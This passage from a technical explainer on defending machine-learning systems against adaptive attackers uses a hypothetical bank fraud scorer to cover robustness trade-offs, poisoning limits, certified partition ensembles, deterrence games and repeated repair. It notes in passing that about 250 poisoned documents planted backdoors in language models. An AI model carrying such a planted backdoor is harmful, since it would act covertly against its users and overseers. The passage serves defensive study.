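times. For a million devices and ε = 0.1, that is 13.8 ÷ 0.095, or about 145 copies. If each copy takes 1.5 kilobytes, the total is roughly 220 kilobytes, and somewhat more in practice because each copy must be more accurate than the published answer. Ben-Eliezer and colleagues also showed how to restart retired copies and use them again, so that the number needed no longer grows with the length of the stream. If a quantity can fall as well as rise, its answer may change many more times, which makes the repair more expensive.

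When a system counts distinct items, a secret cryptographic hash protects it against attackers with limited computing power and needs almost no extra memory. The operator would still have to change the key at every restart to prevent the three-day attack.

### Whether real attackers do this

Many companies may never face the kind of attacker that researchers assume. Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues (2022) argue in *"Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients"* that real attackers prefer simple, low-effort methods to the calculations that dominate research. In one of their case studies, phishing pages that a commercial detector had trouble classifying used simple tricks.

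In *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks*, Raff, Benaroch and Farris (2025) advise most companies against building robust models (ones that attackers can't reliably fool). Such models can take 100 to 1,000 times as much computation to train and are usually less accurate on ordinary data. Attackers may also have an easier route than fooling the model. For example, someone who can get into a hospital's systems to alter a scan could probably alter the patient's record instead. Raff and colleagues cite a study in which attackers with imperfect knowledge succeeded at most 33% of the time, compared with 100% for attackers who knew everything.

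They recommend cheaper measures, such as requiring a credit card to open an account, replacing the model regularly so that old attacks stop working, and auditing random predictions to put an upper bound on how common attacks are. This is sound advice for some companies. A factory that uses a model to predict when its own machines will need repairs has little reason to give up accuracy for protection from attackers who have no access to the model and nothing to gain.

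But these arguments are mostly about how sophisticated attackers are, not whether they adapt. The ring that switches from €900 to €300 payments responds to the defence without computing any gradients, as does someone who keeps resubmitting an image until the classifier makes a mistake. Even the random additions in Herzog and colleagues' tests usually worked. A realistic evaluation can deny the attacker a copy of the model, but it should let the attacker try something else after a failure.

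Raff and colleagues also rate poisoning as unrealistic for the average company, partly because an attacker might have to change a lot of data. Souly and colleagues planted backdoors with 250 documents, which weakens that argument for language models trained on public text. The argument remains more convincing for a company that trains models on data from its own machines.

### When a worst-case standard is worth its cost

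Raff and colleagues offer a simple way to decide. Let A be the ordinary model's accuracy, z the accuracy that a robust model gives up, and p the share of inputs that are attacks. Assume that every attack on the ordinary model succeeds, and that the robust model makes errors at the same rate on attacks as on everything else. If all errors cost the same, the two models break even when

z = pA.

When accuracy is 95% and attacks make up 1% of inputs, the robust model is worth having only if it gives up less than 0.95 percentage points of accuracy.

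Attacks often cost more than ordinary errors. If an error on an attack costs r times as much, solving the same equation gives

z = rpA ÷ (1 − p + rp).

With r = 10, the acceptable loss of accuracy rises to about 8.7 points. Raff and colleagues accept that costly attacks can justify a robust model. They also think robustness is worth considering when attackers have already stolen a company's model or data, or when the company ships its model to customers who can take it apart, as with antivirus software.

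Herzog and colleagues tested malware detectors whose scores can never fall when an attacker adds something to an app, so none of the additions evaded them. But these detectors' F1 scores were 18% to 65% lower than those of similar unprotected models. The best one had an F1 score of 38.4%, compared with 48.1% for its unprotected counterpart.

That protection helped less when defenders could retrain on altered apps. In one experiment, the attacker altered every malicious app, and analysts labelled 400 apps a month for retraining, which could include altered ones. The unprotected detector scored 36.7% or 30.3%, depending on how far the attacker went, so the protected one was better by only 1.7 or 8.1 points. If attackers altered only a small share of malware, the unprotected detector would do better overall. But without altered apps in the retraining data, the strongest attack evaded the unprotected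 detector 96.5% of the time.

For the payment-fraud scorer, it makes more sense to compare costs in euros than accuracy. Suppose a more robust scorer questions 2,000 more honest payments a day, at a cost of €2 each, and misses 20 more ordinary frauds worth €200 each. It then costs an extra €8,000 a day. The ring's switch to €300 payments raised its takings by €63,000 a day. If the robust scorer would have prevented €50,000 of that, it pays for itself when such attacks are under way on more than

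8,000 ÷ 50,000 = 16%

of days, or about 58 days a year.

How many attacks that represents depends on how quickly the bank can stop each one. If it takes five days, about 12 attacks a year would justify the robust scorer. If the bank has to wait 30 days for disputes, two a year would be enough. Better monitoring can therefore substitute for a more robust model, as long as the attacker can't also evade the monitoring.

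The attack rate is the least reliable number in these calculations, because attackers choose their targets. A rate measured before anyone finds a scorer's weakness may be far too low afterwards, and making the scorer more robust may send the ring to another bank. The bank also needs an adaptive test to estimate the loss from an attack, because a test against €900 frauds alone would not have revealed the extra €63,000 a day.

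## Guarantees that hold against an attacker who adapts

Some guarantees provably hold against every attack the adversary model allows, but each depends on an assumption the operator has to check. Other guarantees are impossible for any learner.

### What no learner can promise

Suppose an attacker supplies 50 of a bank's 1,000 training records and can write anything in them. Of the 950 honest records, 50 are purchases of game credit. A classic argument from learning theory compares two possible worlds.

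In one world, all purchases of game credit are fraudulent. The 50 honest records of them are labelled "fraud", and the attacker adds 50 identical purchases labelled "genuine". In the other world, all purchases of game credit are genuine, and the attacker adds 50 labelled "fraud". Either way, the bank receives 50 purchases with each label, so it cannot tell from the data which world it is in. Any fixed rule it learns for game credit is wrong in one of the worlds, where it misclassifies 50 ÷ 950 = 5.3% of the honest records.

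In general, if the attacker controls a share b of the records and the disputed kind makes up a share p of honest data, the two worlds look the same when

(1 − b)p = b, so p = b/(1 − b).

No learner that returns a fixed rule can guarantee a lower error. Tossing a coin for each disputed payment would give an average error of 2.6% in both worlds, which is still far from zero.

*Noise-tolerant Learning Near the Information-theoretic Bound* states the same limit as a bound on the attacker's share, which must stay below ε/(1 + ε) for a learner to reach an error of ε. Learning also takes more records near that limit. In bad cases, the popular strategy of choosing the rule that disagrees with the fewest records needs at least four times as many records each time the gap between the attacker's share and the limit is halved.

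The limit is worse for fraud detection than it looks, because it is expressed as a share of all payments. An attacker who controls 0.1% of the records can force an error rate of about 0.1%. With a million payments a day, that is about 1,000 errors a day, which is also the number of frauds.

The argument no longer applies if the bank checks some game-credit purchases itself, because it could tell from a few verified labels which world it is in. Otherwise, any guarantee depends on b, which the bank can estimate by auditing its training records. If 3,000 randomly chosen records are all correct, the bank can be 95% confident that fewer than 0.1% are false, provided its auditors can recognise a false record.

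### Certified training by partition

Levine and Feizi (2020), in *Deep Partition Aggregation*, described a way of training that limits how much each record can influence an answer. It has three steps:

1. Use a hash of each record to assign it to one of k groups. The assignment depends only on that record's contents, so adding other records cannot move it.
2. Train a separate model on each group. Fix the order of the records and the random seed, so that the same group always produces the same model.
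3. Have all the models vote on each new payment, and return the most popular answer.

Adding or deleting one training record changes one group, and so at most one vote. Suppose 250 models vote 180 to 70 that a payment is fraudulent. If 54 votes switch, the majority still holds, 126 to 124. No set of 54 insertions or deletions can therefore change the result, even if the attacker knows everything about the system. Altering an existing record counts as a deletion and an insertion, which may affect two groups, so the guarantee for this vote covers only 27 altered records.

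In general, if the winning answer gets n₁ votes and the runner-up gets n₂, the number of insertions or deletions that cannot change the answer is at least

(n₁ − n₂ − t)/2, rounded down,

where t is 1 if a tie would go to the runner-up and 0 otherwise.

The bank can use this certificate even if its training data is already poisoned. If an attacker has inserted no more than 54 records, clean data would have produced the same answer. But the certificate does not show that the answer is right. It also does not cover evasion, because a payment can fool models even when they were trained on clean data.

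Even a unanimous vote tolerates at most half as many changes to the data as there are models. Inserting 250 documents planted a backdoor in language models of every size tested. To withstand that many insertions in every case, a developer would need 501 models, each trained on only about 0.2% of the data. Levine and Feizi's results on images show how much such splitting can reduce accuracy.

| Images | Groups | Accuracy without an attack | Insertions or deletions tolerated for half the test images |
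|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 1,200 | 95.85% | 448 |
| Handwritten digits | 3,000 | 93.36% | 509 |
| Small photographs (CIFAR-10) | 50 | 70.16% | 9 |
| Small photographs (CIFAR-10) | 250 | 55.65% | 5 |
| Small photographs (CIFAR-10) | 1,000 | 44.52% | None |

On the photographs, using more groups made the guarantee weaker, because models trained on very little data make conflicting predictions. The fraud scorer would probably have this problem too, since dividing a day's 1,000 frauds among 250 groups leaves four for each model.

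Much less accuracy is lost if the attacker can change only labels. All the models can then share features learned from the whole set of unlabelled records, and a label flip affects only one group. With 1,000 groups, this version was 89.02% accurate on CIFAR-10 and tolerated up to 392 flips for half the test images. It would not protect a bank from fraudsters who add their own payments to the training data.

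The certificate depends on keeping the groups separate, which is easy to get wrong. Levine and Feizi built on earlier code and found that it adjusted each group's images using statistics calculated from the entire training set, so a single record could have influenced every model. An operator can test for such leaks by adding one record, retraining all the models, and checking that only one model file's hash changes. The operator also needs evidence that the number of poisoned records is below the certified limit, which signed records and audits can help provide.

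### Tighter certificates

Levine and Feizi's certificate is pessimistic because it assumes that one bad record always switches a model's vote. Mohgaonkar, Gosch and colleagues (2026), in *Exact Certification of Neural Networks and Partition Aggregation Ensembles against Label Poisoning*, instead calculate how many label flips it takes to switch each model's vote. If ten models vote unanimously and each takes 40 flips to switch, an attacker needs at least 200 flips to force a tie. Under the older certificate's assumption, five flips could be enough.

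On CIFAR-10, the median number of certified label flips was 219 with ten groups and 173 with 1,000. Levine and Feizi had already certified a median of 392, though with a different classifier and a slightly different definition of the median. The main benefit of using ten groups is that only ten models have to be trained instead of 1,000. A single model trained on all the data still had some certified accuracy after 1,000 flips, or 2% of the labels.

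The calculation is exact only for infinitely wide neural networks. Real networks match the theory more closely as they get wider, so an operator could compare a network's outputs with the theory's predictions on a sample of payments before relying on a certificate.

In *Towards Poisoning Robustness Certification for Natural Language Generation*, Ghitu and Wicker (2026) extended the voting method to language models. They distinguish stability, where poisoning cannot change the output, from validity, where poisoning cannot produce a particular harmful output. Validity is often more useful because many wording changes are harmless.

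In one test, researchers split 50,000 examples of software tool use into 500 groups and fine-tuned a copy of a billion-parameter model on each. The ensemble of 500 models chose the right tool 67% of the time, compared with 40% for the model without this training. In the median case, an attacker would have to add or delete about 249 examples, or 0.5% of the data, to make the ensemble call a different valid tool. Each answer took 150 seconds on one graphics processor instead of 0.3, though running the models in parallel would remove most of the delay.

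Guarantees for free text were much weaker. With 20 groups and nine changed examples, the basic method certified an average of half a token or less. The ensemble did better in a test against a known attack that poisoned 10% of the data, cutting the attack's success rate from 48.9% to 5.73% in the most vulnerable case. The attacker did not adapt in that test, so a redesigned attack might succeed more often.

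Scarce labels also make guarantees harder to obtain. In *Certifying Graph Neural Networks Against Label and Structure Poisoning* (2026), which studies networks of linked records, plain partitioning into 100 groups cut accuracy to just over 20%. A new method generally restored it to 70–80%. But when an attacker could poison both labels and links, the data supported only about ten groups, and the method could certify hardly any answers against even one change.

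### Limits on changes to live inputs

Certificates for training data do not limit what an attacker can do to live payments. *Risk Analysis and Design Against Adversarial Actions* (Campi, Carè and colleagues, 2025) studies attacks on live data for models that predict a range for a number. The operator states how far an attacker could move each record, and the method bounds the probability that at least one move within that limit would put the record outside the predicted range. The method needs no extra test data. Its bound covers an attacker who always finds the most damaging move allowed, even if the operator trained the model on only a few altered examples.

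The guarantee's main assumptions are that the original records are independent draws from one distribution and that the attacker stays within the stated region. If the bank allows for changes of up to €50, the guarantee does not cover a fraud ring that switches from €900 payments to €300 payments. The bank can check whether the region is large enough by measuring how far newly confirmed frauds lie from earlier ones, but this will miss changes that nobody has detected.

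### When the attacker sees the sample

Statisticians often use "adaptive" in a narrower sense, for an attacker who sees the collected data before deciding which records to corrupt. An oblivious attacker must choose how to distort the source of the data before sampling. *Adaptive and oblivious statistical adversaries are equivalent* (Blanc and Valiant, 2024) proves that the adaptive attacker has little extra power if the operator collects enough data.

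Their remedy is simple. Suppose a method works on n records against an oblivious attacker. The operator collects a larger set of m records, lets the attacker corrupt it, and then runs the method on n records chosen at random. The attacker can see all m records but does not know which ones the method will use. For the two cases to differ by at most ε in any test of the result, it is enough for m to grow in proportion to

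n⁴(ln d)²/ε⁴,

where d is the number of changes the attacker could make to each record.

This is a polynomial in n, but it can be enormous. If n is 1,000, then n⁴ alone is a trillion, or about 2,700 years of the bank's payments. The theorem does not show that so many records are necessary, but some increase is unavoidable. Suppose an operator wants to estimate how many of a million possible devices are in use, and those in use all appear equally often. The operator can base the estimate on how often devices repeat in the sample, since a smaller group produces more repeats. An adaptive attacker, who sees the sample, can delete those repeats. Blanc and Valiant prove that, ignoring logarithmic factors, the task takes about 1,000 records against an oblivious attacker and a million against an adaptive one.

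The equivalence can also fail when there is no limit on the possible records. In *On the Learnability of Distribution Classes with Adaptive Adversaries*, Lechner, Bie and Kamath (2025) constructed a contrived learning problem that can be solved when an oblivious attacker adds records but not when an adaptive attacker does. This doesn't contradict Blanc and Valiant, because the sample size in their result depends on the number of possible changes.

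*Is nasty noise actually harder than malicious noise?* (Blanc, Huang and colleagues, 2025) compares attackers who corrupt a random subset of records with attackers who choose the subset. For computationally efficient algorithms, the result depends heavily on whether the learner must handle every distribution of data or only a known one.

Blanc and Valiant's guarantee assumes that the attacker corrupts the data once, before the random selection. An operator can enforce this order by signing the full snapshot before drawing the selection, and logging both steps. The theorem does not cover an attacker who watches the resulting model before deciding what to submit next. Drawing another random subset tomorrow will not help if the attacker has already changed tomorrow's payments in response to today's decisions. Published answers can also leak a system's random choices, as they do with streaming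 counters.

Bose, Lessard and colleagues (2025), in *Keeping up with dynamic attackers*, allow the attacker to respond to the learner, which updates its weights after each new record. Each record has a fixed probability of coming from an attacker who has seen every update so far and can submit anything within set limits. They calculate an upper bound on the long-run average loss that any such attacker can cause.

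A running average is simple enough to work out by hand. Suppose the bank tracks the average payment at a merchant, updating it by

new average = (1 − η) × old average + η × latest payment,

where η is a small fixed fraction. Honest payments average €50, the attacker makes 1% of payments, and no payment can exceed €1,000. In the long run, the expected value of the tracked average cannot exceed 0.99 × €50 + 0.01 × €1,000 = €59.50, however cleverly the attacker times the payments.

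Bose and colleagues worked out practical bounds only for estimating averages and for linear classifiers. They also assume that the attacker is equally likely to supply each record. A ring could break that assumption by saving up cards and using them all in one afternoon. The bank can enforce the cap on payments in its code and limit how much any one account or merchant contributes to each update, but a ring with many accounts may still exceed its assumed share.

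### Deterring an attacker who knows the defence

Even if the bank cannot prevent an attack, it may be able to make it unprofitable. A Stackelberg, or leader-follower, game models this situation. The defender commits to a strategy, and the attacker observes it and chooses the best response. The defender therefore takes that response into account when choosing its strategy.

Majumdar and Chavan (2026), in *Defensive Sufficiency in a Stackelberg Model of AI Security*, analyse a race to find a weakness. The defender finds and fixes weaknesses at a rate m and, if the attacker gets there first, repairs the damage at a rate μ. The attacker chooses an amount of search effort a, which costs c per unit and finds weaknesses at a rate ra. A weakness earns the attacker v a day until the defender repairs it. The attacker's expected profit is

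(v/μ) × ra/(ra + m) − ca.

If this cannot rise above zero, the best choice is not to search. That happens when

mμ ≥ vr/c.

Suppose a weakness earns the ring an extra €63,000 a day. A batch of 100 stolen cards costs €4,000 and lets the ring find 0.1 weaknesses a day. If the bank takes one day on average to find a weakness, the time it takes to repair the weakness makes a large difference.

| Average repair time | Ring's best spending on search | Chance the ring finds the weakness first | Ring's expected extra takings |
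|---|---|---|---|
| 5 days | €72,000 | 64% | €203,000 |
| 1 day | €10,000 | 20% | €13,000 |

Faster repair shortens each attack and gives the ring less reason to search. Deterring the ring completely would require mμ to reach 63,000 × 0.1 ÷ 4,000 = 1.575. If repairs took one day, the bank would have to find weaknesses within about 15 hours on average. Majumdar and Chavan show that full deterrence may cost more than the losses it prevents, in which case the defender should accept some attacks.

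This guarantee depends on the attacker seeking profit and on the bank knowing v, r and c. A saboteur who doesn't care about money may not be deterred. The bank can measure how quickly it finds and fixes weaknesses by planting some in test exercises. Past losses give some idea of v, but r and c are harder to observe. Majumdar and Chavan use illustrative figures and have not fitted the model to real attacks.

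### When the attacker's aims are uncertain

Adversarial risk analysis replaces the known payoffs with the defender's beliefs about them. In the race above, suppose the bank repairs weaknesses in a day and thinks a stolen card costs between €20 and €100, with every price equally likely. Its current defences would deter the ring if cards cost at least €63, so the bank puts the chance of deterrence at 37 ÷ 80, or 46%.

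Prices are easier to guess than an attacker's beliefs. A ring's choice depends on what it thinks the scorer will flag, and that belief may depend on what it thinks the bank expects it to do. Naveiro and colleagues note that this reasoning could continue for many levels. They suggest stopping when the defender has no more information and using a deliberately vague estimate for the rest.

Simulating more attackers makes the forecast more precise, but the forecast still depends just as much on the bank's assumptions. The method therefore guarantees only that the bank makes the best decision according to its own beliefs. It also learns what untouched payments look like from data it assumes are clean, so poisoning those data could undermine it.

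The bank can test its beliefs by recording a forecast before each change to the scorer and comparing it with the frauds that follow. If fraudsters repeatedly make changes that the bank gave a 5% chance, its assumptions are wrong. The bank can also widen the ranges and see whether its preferred decision changes.

### Defences that change

An operator can also make a defence harder to predict. Suppose the bank has two fraud scorers. Against the older one, the ring expects to earn €90 from one €900 payment or €720 from three €300 payments. Against the newer one, it expects €630 from the single payment or €90 from the three. If the ring knows which scorer is running, it can choose the better pattern and expect to earn at least €630.

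If the bank instead picks a scorer at random for each payment, using the older one 46% of the time, either pattern earns the ring about €381. Knowing these odds doesn't help the ring. A scorer trained on both kinds of fraud would do much better, limiting the ring to €90 with either pattern. Randomising makes most sense when no single model can handle all the known attacks.

The calculation assumes that the ring cannot predict the choice and has only these two patterns. A third pattern might beat both scorers. The defence would also be weaker if the ring could easily retry, as happened with the randomised image classifier. Choosing one scorer for the whole day would be worse, because the ring could use a few cards in the morning to find out which one was running.

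The bank can check that its choice of scorer is unpredictable by giving testers everything except the secret random numbers and asking them to predict which scorer will handle each payment. They should do no better than someone who knows only the odds of each scorer being chosen. The bank should also test new patterns against both scorers. Kegelmeyer's 2014 briefing lists proofs about the trade-offs of such "moving target" defences among Sandia's work, but gives no results.

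### Repair over many rounds

Majumdar and Chavan also ask whether a defender who keeps finding and fixing weaknesses will eventually finish. They prove that this happens with probability 1 for a finite set of attacks if three conditions hold. Every unresolved attack must have at least some fixed chance of discovery in each round, every discovery must lead to a working repair, and later updates must preserve earlier repairs. With N attacks and a discovery chance of at least ε per round, the probability that any remain after t rounds is at most

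N(1 − ε)ᵗ.

For 1,000 attacks and a 5% chance of discovery each week, it takes 194 weeks to bring this bound below 5%.

Repairing whole families of attacks can be much faster than repairing one attack at a time. Suppose the bank tests one of 1,000 fraud patterns at random each day and fixes only that pattern. Fixing them all will take about 7,485 days on average, or more than 20 years. If the patterns form 20 families of 50 and each repair covers a whole family, the average falls to 72 days.

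The result is weaker for an infinite set of attacks. Suppose the defender fixes attack 1 in the first round, attack 2 in the second, and so on. The defender eventually fixes every attack, but after any round infinitely many still work, and an adaptive attacker needs only one. This matters for language models, because longer conversations and new tools keep making new attacks possible. Payments have a finite number of combinations of amount, merchant and time, but so many that the finite guarantee may be of little practical use.

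Discovery is the hardest condition to check. The bank can plant test frauds of many kinds and measure how often its staff find them, but the result is weak evidence about kinds that nobody thought to plant. The chance of discovery can fall over time without preventing eventual repair, as long as the sum of the chances over all rounds grows without limit. A chance of 10% ÷ t in round t meets this condition, but 10% ÷ t² falls too fast. Reports of real incidents also count as discoveries, although they come after somebody has suffered a loss.

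The bank can check its repairs by rerunning every past attack after each update. It should also test a set of honest payments, since a scorer that blocked everything would pass the first test. Majumdar and Chavan built a prototype that checks such requirements automatically for filters on language-model prompts. If a system's answers are partly random, one successful retest isn't enough, so the operator has to state an acceptable failure rate and run enough tests to support it.

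Ordinary retraining can easily break the requirement to preserve earlier repairs. When the scorer was retrained only on recent frauds, for example, it let the ring return to €900 payments. Even if retraining converges, the final model may have lost some earlier repairs.
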